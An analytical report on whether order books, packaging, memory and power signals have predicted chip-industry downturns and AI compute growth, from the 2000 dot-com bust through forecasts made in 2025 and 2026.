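| Month | Orders ($ million) | Billings ($ million) | Ratio of three-month averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| April | 60 | 100 | 0.87 |
| June | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| October | 60 | 60 | 0.69 |
| December | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |

The ratio takes three months to show the full fall in orders. By December it is back at 1 even though the company is 40% smaller, so a forecaster also has to watch the dollar value of orders.

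SEMI stopped publishing its book-to-bill ratio after the December 2016 figure but continued to publish billings. SEMI's *Billings Report* attributes the decision to changes in how some participating companies reported their orders. Order data has become scarcer since then. In January 2025, ASML announced that it would stop reporting quarterly bookings from 2026.

### 2000–2001: the dot-com boom

Chip sales reached a record $204 billion in 2000. Worldwide investment in chip equipment rose from $25 billion to $48 billion that year, according to a speaker at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). The economist Kenneth Flamm told the symposium that a fab takes one to two years to build, which meant that much of the new capacity was due to open after the boom had ended.

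Monthly chip sales fell from $18.4 billion in September 2000 to about $18.3 billion in November and $17.9 billion in December. SEMI's book-to-bill ratio for chip equipment had been slipping since August, as Vision Systems Design's *Semiconductor equipment sales continue to decline* (2001) reported, but it was still 1.12 in November, and a ratio above 1 normally means growth. It first fell below 1 in December, and chip sales were already falling by the time SEMI published that figure.

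The book-to-bill ratio then fell to 0.42 in April 2001, the lowest in ten years. Vision Systems Design's *Book-to-bill ratio drops steadily* (2001) reports that cancellations of earlier orders contributed significantly to the fall. SEMI also revised its early figures down, from 0.77 to 0.71 for February and from 0.64 to 0.59 for March. A test of the indicator that used the revised figures would rely on information that nobody had at the time.

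Industry forecasters reacted slowly. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), whose members are chipmakers that can see their own order books, publishes the main industry forecast. In May 2001 WSTS forecast sales of $177 billion for the year, and in October it cut this to about $139 billion (The Register, 2001). The October figure was right, but the May forecast was 27% too high, even though equipment orders had been shrinking for months.

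In the 2001 downturn, chip orders recovered before equipment orders. VLSI Research put the August 2001 book-to-bill ratio at 1.02 for chips, up from 0.81 in July, but at only 0.61 for equipment (Semiconductor Digest, 2001). Chip sales stopped falling in the fourth quarter, but the equipment ratio didn't pass 1 until March 2002 (Vision Systems Design, *North America book-to-bill ratio hits 1.04*). Chipmakers were using only about 75% of their capacity in August 2001, so they had little reason to buy more equipment until their factories filled up.

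The most famous case of a company misreading its orders is Cisco, which makes networking equipment. Customers tired of waiting for its products ordered from several distributors at once, and Cisco took the duplicates for real demand. Its backlog disappeared when they cancelled, according to MH&L News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts*. Its chief executive, John Chambers, said the company went from 70% growth to negative growth in January 2001 (eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall*).

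Cisco had also tried to protect itself against shortages by stockpiling components with long lead times and committing to buy more. Cisco (2001) recorded a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory in the quarter that ended in April. Its sales for the full year still rose 18%, so the collapse was not visible in annual revenue. Cisco's software tracked orders closely but could not identify duplicates, and Los Angeles Times (2001) described its failure as a blow to the belief that such systems could anticipate demand.

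### 2017–2019: memory and crypto-mining

The equipment book-to-bill ratio was 0.91 in October 2016 and 0.96 in November, according to Semiconductor Digest's *North American semiconductor equipment industry posts December 2016 book-to-bill ratio of 1.06* (2017). Equipment billings rose from $1.63 billion in October to $2.27 billion the following May, although a forecaster might have expected a slowdown from those ratios. SEMI (2017) attributed the increase to investment by memory makers and foundries.

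Chip sales grew another 13.7% in 2018, and few forecasters expected a downturn. Semiconductor For You's *Industry Forecast Projects Sales Will Increase 15.9 Percent in 2018* (2018) reported that in late 2018 WSTS predicted growth of 2.6% for 2019. WSTS (2019) changed its forecast to a fall of 3.0% by February and 12.1% in May, which turned out almost exactly right. Other forecasters were no quicker. iConnect007's *Chip Forecast Takes a 10-Percentage-Point Downside Swing* (2019) reported that IHS Markit went from predicting growth of 2.9% in December to a fall of 7.4% in May. In July, Gartner (2019) still expected a fall of only 9.6%.

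Memory accounted for most of the decline, with WSTS expecting memory revenue to fall by about a third. Gartner expected the price of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, to fall 42%. If other memory prices fell at the same rate, these forecasts imply that makers would sell about 16% more memory (0.67 ÷ 0.58 = 1.16). Revenue can therefore be a poor guide to the amount of memory sold in a slump as well as in a boom.

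South Korea's export figures were available sooner than the industry's own statistics. The trade ministry publishes each month's chip exports, which are mostly memory, on the first day of the next month. On January 1, 2019, it reported that December exports had fallen below the previous year's level. Worldwide sales first showed a year-over-year decline in the January figures, which came out in March. The Korean data gave about two months' notice because they were published faster. Exports are finished goods, so the figures didn't provide information about future sales. They also gave a false signal in March and April 2020, when exports fell while worldwide sales kept growing.

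Forecasts of equipment sales were more accurate. SEMI (2018) predicted record sales for 2018, a dip in 2019 and a new high in 2020. Sales fell 7% in 2019 and rose 19% in 2020. Toolmakers may have had an advantage because their customers discuss factory plans with them a year or more ahead.

Nvidia's troubles in this period came instead from sales to cryptocurrency miners, who were buying graphics processors designed and marketed for gaming. Nvidia reported these sales as gaming revenue. In 2022, the SEC charged the company with failing to disclose that mining was a significant part of its gaming growth in its 2018 fiscal year, and Nvidia settled (SEC, 2022). Its gaming revenue fell from $1.76 billion in the quarter to October 2018 to $954 million in the next, after cryptocurrency prices dropped and left retailers with unsold cards.

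The orders were genuine and customers paid for the cards, so checking for duplicate orders would have found none. Analysts had misjudged who was buying and why. Investors who assumed the buyers were gamers expected steady demand, but much of it depended on the price of cryptocurrency.

### 2020–2023: shortage, then glut

Carmakers cut their chip orders in spring 2020 because they expected a long slump. When car sales recovered, foundries had already given the capacity to makers of computers and phones. Delivery times for many chips passed six months, buyers built up stocks, and the US government sent chip companies a questionnaire about orders and inventories. Worldwide chip sales rose 26% in 2021.

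Demand for phones and computers weakened in 2022. In August, WSTS still forecast that global chip sales would grow 4.6% in 2023. On September 1, South Korea's trade ministry reported that the country's chip exports had fallen in August for the first time in over two years. In November, WSTS changed its 2023 forecast to a 4.1% fall, and sales ultimately fell 8.2%.

The shortage was real, but orders placed during it were a poor predictor of what customers would need in 2023. Buyers who had stocked up could use their inventories for months, so chip orders fell more than phone and computer sales did.

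### How early the turns showed

The table adds three episodes in which SEMI's ratio or order figures are available.

| Turn in chip sales | What orders did | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from late 2000 | Equipment ratio below 1 from December 2000 | None |
| Sales stop falling, fourth quarter of 2001 | Chip ratio above 1 in August 2001; equipment ratio in March 2002 | About a month; several months late |
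| No fall in 2005 | Equipment ratio of 0.80 in April 2005 | False alarm |
| Fall from October 2008 | Equipment ratio of 0.81 in April 2008 | At least six months |
| Recovery from March 2009 | Equipment orders up slightly in April 2009 | None |
| Boom of 2017 | Equipment ratio of 0.91 in October 2016 | False alarm |

Circuits Assembly's *Semi Gear Orders Slide in April* took the 2005 reading as a sign of a likely slowdown. Growth in chip sales fell from 28% in 2004 to about 7% in 2005, so the signal was right about the direction, but no downturn followed. The 2008 reading, reported by CIOL (2008), was the best signal of the group. By April 2009, equipment orders were 77% lower than a year earlier, according to Circuits Assembly's *Semi Gear Demand Grows Finally* (2009).

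Two of the four readings below 1 came before a fall in annual sales, and only one of those came early. Four episodes are too few to draw the kind of curve that Drehmann and Juselius use, and a full list of months below 1 could give a different hit rate. Still, none of these readings came at least a year before a downturn, the minimum lead that Drehmann and Juselius ask for.

Equipment orders did not make upturns easier to predict, because they recovered at about the same time as chip sales or later. Orders were a good sign that a boom was under way, but they exaggerated its size, as when equipment investment nearly doubled in 2000.

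### Against a plain trend

Every autumn, WSTS forecasts chip sales for the coming year. Sales grew about 3.2% a year on average from 2000 to 2016, so a forecaster with no order data could have predicted 3.2% growth for every year after 2016.

| Year | WSTS forecast the previous autumn | Actual growth | WSTS error (points) | Error of a 3.2% trend (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | +3.3% | +21.6% | 18.3 | 18.4 |
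| 2018 | +7.0% | +13.7% | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| 2019 | +2.6% | −12.0% | 14.6 | 15.2 |
| 2020 | +5.9% | +6.8% | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 2021 | +8.4% | +26.2% | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| 2022 | +8.8% | +3.3% | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| 2023 | −4.1% | −8.2% | 4.1 | 11.4 |
| Average | | | 9.7 | 11.7 |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the trend by about two points a year. Half of that advantage comes from 2023, when WSTS made its forecast after sales had started to fall. The forecasts were wrong by 15 to 18 points in their three worst years, 2017, 2019 and 2021.

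A simple calendar rule does no better at predicting peaks. In *The deconstruction of a Semiconductor Cycle*, Aasholm (2025) noted that sales should peak in the last quarter of 2025 if the industry followed its usual 16-quarter cycle, though he doubted that the cycle still existed. TSMC's monthly revenue was still setting records in October 2026.

*Human vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2025) compared WSTS's current-quarter forecasts from January 2018 to August 2023 with statistical models that used only past sales, across 110 product categories. WSTS produces two forecasts a year from meetings of industry experts and two by updating the previous forecast with a formula. When the models had to forecast a full three months ahead, even the best one had an average absolute error 17% larger than the experts'.

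For the total chip market, however, a seasonal trend model had an average error 14% smaller than WSTS's across all four forecasts a year, and 56% smaller when Steinmeister and Pauly also gave it data for the first month of the quarter, which WSTS publishes at the same time as its forecast. Company insiders' knowledge of orders seems to help much more in forecasting individual products than the whole market. The study covers forecasts only one quarter ahead, where a trend is hard to beat, so it doesn't show whether orders help in forecasting a year or two ahead.

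In *Determinants of the semiconductor industry cycles*, Liu (2005) tested orders alongside other indicators using a vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. The data were monthly growth in worldwide chip sales from 1990 to 2001 and 12 candidate explanations, including new orders, North American equipment orders, inventories, factory utilization and a chip stock index. A model with all 13 series and four months of history would need 53 coefficients for each equation, estimated from at most 144 months. With so many coefficients and so little data, a model can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

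Liu and Chyi (2006), in *A Markov regime-switching model for the semiconductor industry cycles*, used sales from 1990 to August 2003 and no order data. This type of model assumes that the industry switches between states, such as boom and slump, each with its own typical growth rate, and estimates the probability of being in each state. A model based only on sales can recognize a slump quickly once sales weaken, but it has little evidence of one before then.

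In *Investigating the semiconductor industry cycles*, Aubry and Renou-Maissant (2013) examined sales from 1991 to mid-2010 alongside equipment orders, inventories and stock prices. They found that short-run relationships often go in both directions. Chipmakers order more tools when sales rise, so equipment orders partly reflect the sales a forecaster would use them to predict.

A second paper on the same period, *Semiconductor industry cycles* (Aubry and Renou-Maissant, 2014), compared forecasting models on data not used to fit them. The most accurate were Bayesian models, which start from a simple assumption about each series, such as that it will continue much as before, and depart from it only when the data give good reason to. They beat both ordinary vector autoregressions and models that used past sales alone, which is the best academic evidence that outside indicators improve on a trend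 forecast. But the indicators included a chip stock index as well as equipment orders, so the improvement can't be attributed to orders alone.

### Did binding contracts hold?

Cisco's accounts for 2001 show that it settled some of its purchase commitments for about $200 million, or 61% of the $329 million it had set aside for them. It recorded the remaining $129 million as a benefit. Its suppliers recovered a good part of their money, but Cisco did not take the components.

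Suppliers set stricter terms during the 2021 shortage. Microchip, an American maker of control chips, gave priority to customers who placed orders they could not cancel for 12 months. When a glut followed, Microchip let customers postpone deliveries, and it ended the program in early 2024. Its quarterly sales fell from $2.29 billion in mid-2023 to $1.03 billion at the end of 2024. The orders were contractually binding, but Microchip wanted to keep its customers, and shipping them chips they didn't need would only have delayed their next orders.

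GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, had signed multi-year agreements with minimum volumes. It renegotiated some of them and collected payments from customers that took fewer wafers than they had agreed to. In August 2022 Nvidia recorded $570 million of charges for inventory it held and a further $650 million for purchase obligations that exceeded its expected demand.

In the turbine bust of the early 2000s, Calpine similarly gave up deposits rather than take machines it couldn't use. Suppliers in these cases usually got some money from their contracts, but the contracts didn't make buyers take the goods on schedule. A forecaster can therefore use a take-or-pay contract to estimate the minimum a buyer will pay, but if demand falls, the chips will probably arrive later or in smaller numbers.

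## How the signals have performed since 2023

AI chip sales have kept growing since 2023, so the order data can't yet be tested against a downturn. The smaller tests so far are a surge, a slowdown in growth and two alarms in early 2025. As in past cycles, a useful signal should come early enough to act on and predict the change better than extending the existing trend would.

### The surge of 2023 and the slower growth since

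The computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table adds up the estimates for each Nvidia and Google chip in Epoch AI's production data, counting a B200 as 2.5 H100 equivalents. It leaves out other chip designers, whose figures start only in 2024.

| Quarter | New compute (thousand H100e) | Growth on previous quarter |
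|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 91 | – |
| Q1 2023 | 117 | 28% |
| Q2 2023 | 245 | 110% |
| Q3 2023 | 394 | 61% |
| Q4 2023 | 534 | 36% |
| Q1 2024 | 693 | 30% |
| Q2 2024 | 824 | 19% |
| Q3 2024 | 1,015 | 23% |
| Q4 2024 | 1,516 | 49% |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 26% a quarter, so the surge was mostly over by the end of 2023.

Broad indicators moved in the opposite direction from AI compute in 2023. Worldwide chip sales fell, and in July TSMC told investors to expect its revenue to fall by about 10%. Counts of Nvidia's chips understated the growth in compute. Its data center GPU shipments rose 42%, from 2.64 million in 2022 to 3.76 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). Most of the extra compute came from the H100, which has about three times the peak speed of the A100 it replaced.

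Nvidia gave the first clear signal on May 24, 2023, when it forecast revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter to July, over 50% more than analysts expected. The forecast came too late to signal the start of the surge, because new compute was already doubling that quarter, but it did signal growth in the next two quarters. Nvidia's purchase commitments rose at the same time as its sales. They went from about $7 billion in April 2023 to $17 billion in October, a 2.3-fold increase, while new compute rose 2.2-fold between the second and fourth quarters. The commitments were more useful in 2024 because, after staying between $16 billion and $19 billion until April, they jumped to about $28 billion in July, a quarter before Blackwell chips pushed up new compute.

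Packaging gave the best warning of the slowdown. TSMC said in July 2023 that it would roughly double its CoWoS capacity by the end of 2024. Monthly capacity was 14,000–15,000 wafers in December 2023, and the 2024 projection was 33,000–35,000, about 2.3 times as much. New compute from Nvidia and Google grew 2.8-fold in 2024. A forecast based on TSMC's plan would have been somewhat too low, but it would have shown more than a year ahead that sixfold growth was ending. Extending the 2023 trend would have given about 3.2 million H100e for the last quarter of 2024, more than twice the actual figure.

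A longer trend would have been almost as good a predictor as the packaging plan. According to Epoch AI, total computing power from Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, the same rate as the packaging plan. However, nobody could have calculated this figure in 2023, because it includes the years being predicted.

Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but the evidence was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggested that the apparent slowdown might reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July. Nvidia then sold $20 billion of its new generation the next quarter. The compute in Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs also doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100e, while the number of chips rose only about 65%, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A forecaster who treated the mid-2026 figures as the end of 2.5-fold growth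 would probably have raised a false alarm.

### January 2025: Nvidia's packaging orders

In January 2025, Taiwanese newspapers reported that Nvidia was cutting its CoWoS orders. One report, relayed by TrendForce, estimated the cut at up to 80% of Nvidia's orders for CoWoS-S from TSMC and the smaller foundry UMC, and projected that TSMC would lose 1–2% of its revenue. It attributed the cut to the end of the Hopper generation and weak demand for two planned Blackwell products.

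CoWoS-S, the older version of the process, puts all the dies on one large piece of silicon. CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges set in a cheaper material, which makes it easier to build large packages such as Blackwell's. Another newspaper, the Commercial Times, reported that Nvidia was moving orders from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L and that overall demand for CoWoS had not changed. But it also reported that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because their demand was slowing.

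Jensen Huang confirmed at a supplier's event in Taichung that Nvidia would convert CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L, and said it was "actually increasing capacity" in the newer process, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA ordering more CoWoS-L advanced packaging from TSMC*. His assurance was weak evidence on its own because he had an obvious interest in calming investors.

The estimated revenue loss was a better reason for doubt. TSMC earned about 8% of its 2024 revenue from advanced packaging, according to TrendForce (2025). If the entire estimated loss of 1–2% of revenue had come from packaging, it would have equaled an eighth to a quarter of that business. The 80% figure covered one customer's orders for one version of the process.

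By late February, TrendForce had relayed reports that Nvidia had taken about 70% of TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity for 2025 and might order more after the announcement of OpenAI's Stargate program. TrendForce also reported that packaging orders would taper as Hopper ended, while TSMC's 5 nm and 4 nm lines were full. Analysts thought some of those wafers were replacing tens of thousands lost in a January earthquake, so the full lines did not prove there was new demand. TSMC's packaging capacity roughly doubled over the year.

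The leak was probably right about CoWoS-S but wrong about AI demand. Epoch AI's later estimates show that the shift away from CoWoS-S was under way in late 2024. Sales of H100s and H200s fell 14% between the third and fourth quarters, but Nvidia also sold about 200,000 B200s, and the total compute it sold rose by nearly half. Someone tracking only CoWoS-S would have wrongly concluded that Nvidia's sales were shrinking.

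### February 2025: Microsoft's cancelled leases

A month later, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported, based on industry contacts, that Microsoft had cancelled US data center leases totalling "a couple of hundred megawatts" with at least two private operators. They said it had also slowed the conversion of preliminary agreements into leases, and they inferred that it might have more capacity than it needed.

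Microsoft responded that it might adjust its plans in some areas but would still spend more than $80 billion in the fiscal year to June 2025, and it spent about $88 billion. Chief executive Satya Nadella said Microsoft had added more than 2 GW of capacity that year, roughly ten times the capacity of the cancelled leases. In October 2025, its finance chief expected the company to be short of capacity until at least June 2026, which is hard to reconcile with oversupply.

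In March, TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned about 2 GW of projects in the US and Europe over six months. That is too much to dismiss as routine, but TD Cowen linked the retreat to Microsoft's decision not to take on more of OpenAI's training work, and said that Google and Meta had taken over some of the space. In January, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI turned to Oracle and others. OpenAI's total capacity still tripled during 2025.

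The observation was accurate and informative about Microsoft, but it was a false alarm about AI scaling because demand had moved to other companies. A forecaster could have tested it by checking whether the abandoned sites stayed empty. Contrary evidence took about a month to appear for the packaging alarm and several months for the Microsoft one.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run feasible by the end of the decade. It looked at power, chip production, training data and the "latency wall", a limit set by delays that adding chips can't remove. For each constraint, it estimated the supply from published plans and trends, and assumed that one company could use 10–40% of the power or chips for a run lasting two to nine months.

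Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit and chip production the next, while data and latency allowed larger runs in its central estimates. The 2030 figure can't be checked yet, but several of the intermediate estimates can.

| Quantity | Forecast or assumption in 2024 | Outcome |
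|---|---|---|
| H100 sales in 2024 | 1.5–2 million | About 2.7 million, including H200s |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2025 | About 54,000 | About 70,000 |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2026 | About 87,000 | 90,000–130,000 |
| North American AI data centers, end of 2025 | About 6.5 GW | About 9–13 GW |
| Largest single campus | 1–5 GW by 2030 | Above 1 GW in 2026 |
| Largest training run in 2025 | About 2×10^26 FLOP | About 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |

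The CoWoS forecasts apply TSMC's announced growth of 60% a year to the 2024 projection. The power forecast applies Epoch AI's 47% annual growth to 3 GW at the end of 2023. The outcome for power is a rough estimate, the product of three figures: the 12–16 million H100e running worldwide, the 72% of AI compute that has gone to the US since 2022 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and 1.1 kW per H100e, the average implied by OpenAI's disclosed capacity. The training-run forecast works backwards from 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030, using Epoch AI's fourfold annual growth.

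Every checkable figure from Epoch AI was too low or at the low end. Epoch AI had deliberately chosen conservative assumptions and used suppliers' published plans, which suppliers raise as orders arrive. A published expansion plan is therefore closer to a minimum than to a central estimate, at least while demand exceeds supply.

The 2024 forecast was that packaging and HBM, rather than wafers, would limit AI chip production in the near term, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that this happened in 2025. The forecast also assumed that data center GPUs would use around 20% of leading-edge wafers, but AI chips now take a majority of TSMC's 3 nm output, a possibility mentioned in the 2024 analysis but left out of its main case. It is still unclear whether power will be the first limit by 2030.

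### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how AI might overtake human researchers within a few years. Its compute forecast, by Romeo Dean, estimated the world's stock of AI compute at about 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 and projected 100 million by December 2027. That is growth of about 2.25-fold a year, combining 1.65-fold growth in the number of dies with 1.35-fold growth in the speed of each.

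At that rate, the stock would have reached about 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million had been sold by then, so the forecast was about 8% too low after nine months. The error is probably growing. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock will end the year at about 53 million H100e, compared with 41 million in Dean's forecast. If sales then kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach 100 million in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than Dean forecast.

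The scenario also gave its fictional leading developer, OpenBrain, 2.5 million H100e and 2 GW of power in late 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e and 1.9 GW. The power figure was close, but the compute figure was too high because the scenario assumed more efficient chips than OpenAI had.

The forecast has a good record, but this is weak evidence for using order data, because growth was steady over the period and extrapolating a simple trend would also have worked. Much of *AI 2027*'s argument also depends on what AI systems do with the compute, which can't be confirmed from chip supply data.

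### Do longer lead times slow scaling?

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a September 2025 article for Epoch AI that compute growth was likely to slow soon. They assume that investors will increase AI spending by perhaps ten times, wait for the resulting product, and then decide whether to continue, because the returns are too uncertain to spend a thousand times more in one step. Larger projects take longer to finish, so each wait is longer than the last.

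| Main constraint | Value of the developer's compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million–$1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

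Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

The delay accumulates, so it can reach five years even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps. If the first 2.2-fold step takes a year and each later step takes a third of a year longer than the one before, five steps would take more than eight years instead of five.

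The first year's evidence goes against the forecast. Epoch AI reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in court testimony, about three times its 2025 total. The 2.2-fold trend would have taken its spending from about $13 billion a year in mid-2025 to $29 billion in mid-2026. This year's rise in GPU rental prices could explain part of the difference. But even if all of OpenAI's compute had become 30% more expensive, $50 billion would still buy what $38 billion bought before.

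Anthropic's spending grew even faster. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent more than 20 times as much on compute and infrastructure as in all of 2023, when it spent $433 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

The lead times were roughly right. Abilene, which the article used as an example, took about two and a half years from land clearing to its last building, in line with the two to three years in the table. Meta's Hyperion may come sooner than the article's date of late 2029 or 2030, since Epoch AI now expects it to hold 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

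The argument's weak point is its assumption that investors wait for one project to finish before starting the next. A company that starts a new two-year project every year completes one a year, so the long lead time doesn't slow its pace. AI developers' contracts look more like this. Anthropic has signed commitments that stretch to 2045, and utilities and data center customers have reserved turbines for 2031. Anthropic also skipped the lead time by renting Colossus 1, which was already built.

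Edelman and Ho anticipated some of these objections. They wrote that political will could shorten lead times, that developers could apply for permits before they had funding, and that better benchmarks might let investors judge returns before a product went on sale. They also thought the effect might be only half as large as they had estimated.

Their argument could still prove right at a larger scale. The rows for fabs matter most above $30 billion, a level OpenAI and Anthropic have only recently reached. Money could also become scarcer. According to Epoch AI, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

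Forecasts a few months ahead have been much more accurate. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's error was under 1%, compared with 3% for extending the companies' 70% annual growth from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion, which would have given about $161 billion. By February, though, the companies had already published their spending plans for the year.

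### The training runs nobody can score

All of these tests compare signals with chips, buildings or spending, but very few can also compare them with training runs, because the developers of the largest models no longer publish how much compute they use.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited 62 AI systems using public records up to August 12, 2026. It found no training-compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose weights the developer keeps private), including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate. The sample isn't a complete list of models, so the exact proportion matters less than the pattern.

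Most training runs with known compute are of open-weight models, whose developers usually have far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google. A forecaster who scored order data only against those runs might get results that don't apply to the frontier.

Researchers often estimate a closed model's training compute from the size of the developer's cluster and the length of the run. Testing a chip-based forecast against such an estimate partly compares the chip data with itself, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it is.

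The gap also affects forecasts of ability. Whitfill and colleagues used METR time horizons to connect compute with ability, but Costa found only seven systems with both a time horizon and a training-compute estimate. The seven come from a narrow period, and a line fitted to them can't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or data.

Outsiders could therefore check both sides of the 2025 alarms against later chip sales, but they can't check a claim such as "OpenAI's largest run grew fivefold in 2026" that way. Edelman and Ho wrote that developers might keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. More than a year later, outsiders still can't tell whether this happened.

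Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. If such reports separated final training runs from experiments, forecasters could check the least certain step between a chip order and a training run.

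## Combining the signals into a forecast

Developers don't publish how they divide their compute, so a forecaster has to start from how much compute can exist. Every AI chip needs a logic die, packaging, memory and space in a powered data center, so the scarcest of the four limits how much new compute can start running next year.

### Finding the scarcest input

The scarcest input has changed about once a year. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2024, the four big American chip designers used 98% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and 64% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With the same mix of chips, they could have raised output by only 2% before running out of packaging, but by 56% before running out of memory. A year later they used 84% of the packaging and 97% of the memory. A forecaster still watching packaging would have seen room for 19% more chips, when memory allowed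 only 3% more.

To find next year's limit, the forecaster converts all four supplies into H100e and takes the lowest. Rough figures for 2026 look like this:

| Input | Estimated 2026 supply | Conversion | Ceiling (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 1.2 million CoWoS wafers | 38 H100e per wafer | 46 |
| Advanced logic | 1.2 million wafers for AI | 33 H100e per wafer | 40 |
| Memory | 4.3 billion GB of HBM | 115 GB per H100e | 38 |
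| Powered space | 28 GW | 0.96 kW per H100e | 29 |

The packaging row assumes that every slot holds a B300. For logic, 3 nm production at the late-2025 rate would be 1.6 million wafers a year, and Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of it. Nvidia's older 4 nm-class chips add about 0.3 million wafers if they use as many as in 2025. The conversion from wafers to H100e is based on 2025's chips, which provided about 13 million H100e from 400,000 wafers.

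The memory figure also comes from Chiam and colleagues, who calculate that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free 27.7 billion gigabits of memory, nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. For power, Dylan Patel said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that the US would add roughly 20 GW in 2026. If the US keeps its 72% share of new AI compute, the world would add about 28 GW.

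Logic, packaging and memory limit how many chips the industry can sell, and power limits how many can run. If sales grew 2.5-fold, they would reach about 33 million H100e in 2026, which is below the memory limit but above the power limit. Some chips would have to wait for power or replace older ones.

Power may be less scarce than the table suggests. C.C. Wei told investors in January that cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier and now saw TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck, according to Stratechery. The table also applies the B300's power use to every chip, and Nvidia's newer Rubin should do more computing per watt. Patel estimates that 1 GW of Rubins needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm (summarized in Kandek 2026). At that rate, chips from AI's 3 nm wafers would use about 17 GW. Older chips would use another 10 GW or so, which would make logic about as scarce as power.

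Analysts also disagree about which input is scarcest. In March, Chiam and colleagues named 3 nm logic. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* argues that the bottleneck moved to HBM in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

With ceilings this close, extra supply of one input adds little. If memory makers produced 25% more HBM, the memory ceiling would rise to 47 million H100e, but output could rise only to 40 million, the logic ceiling. A 25% increase in packaging would not raise output.

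Because the ceilings are close together, the best forecast is below the lowest central estimate. Suppose logic and memory each have a central estimate of 40 million, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 8 million. Either could turn out low, so the lower of the two averages about 35.5 million. With four such inputs, the lowest averages about 31.8 million.

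A forecaster should compare the limits that each input sets on AI compute, rather than how fast those limits grow. A Stanford course page names energy as the current bottleneck because energy capacity grows 15% a year, more slowly than chip production or memory bandwidth. It also gives 15% as the growth rate of effective supply. But AI compute has been growing far faster because AI started out using only a small part of the world's energy capacity. If the supply of an input starts at four times what AI needs and grows 15% a year while the need doubles each year, the input becomes scarce after about two and a half years.

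### Matching signals to horizons

The table gives approximate ranges for warning time, measured up to the day the chips start running, with three to six months allowed between sale and use.

| Signal | Months of warning | What it helps forecast | Main distortion | Access cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU rental prices | 0 | Current shortage or surplus | Few chips change hands | Public index; some reports paid |
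| TSMC revenue by process | 5–8 | World chip supply | Phones use the same processes | Free |
| Nvidia's purchase commitments | 6–24 | Nvidia's output | Price rises, multi-year terms | Free |
| HBM contracts | 7–22 | World chip supply | Price rises, stockpiling | Free, but few volumes disclosed |
| CoWoS expansion plans | 12–24 | World chip supply | Outlets repeating one source | Mostly free; detailed models paid |
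| Permits and satellite images | 6–24 | Largest single site | Construction delays | Permits free but slow to collect; sharp images paid |
| New fabs | About 36 | Upper limit on chip supply | Dates move; other buyers | Free |
| Turbine reservations | 36–60 | Power in the 2030s | Most buyers are utilities | Free |

None of these signals directly forecasts the largest training run, which also depends on how much of its fleet the developer uses.

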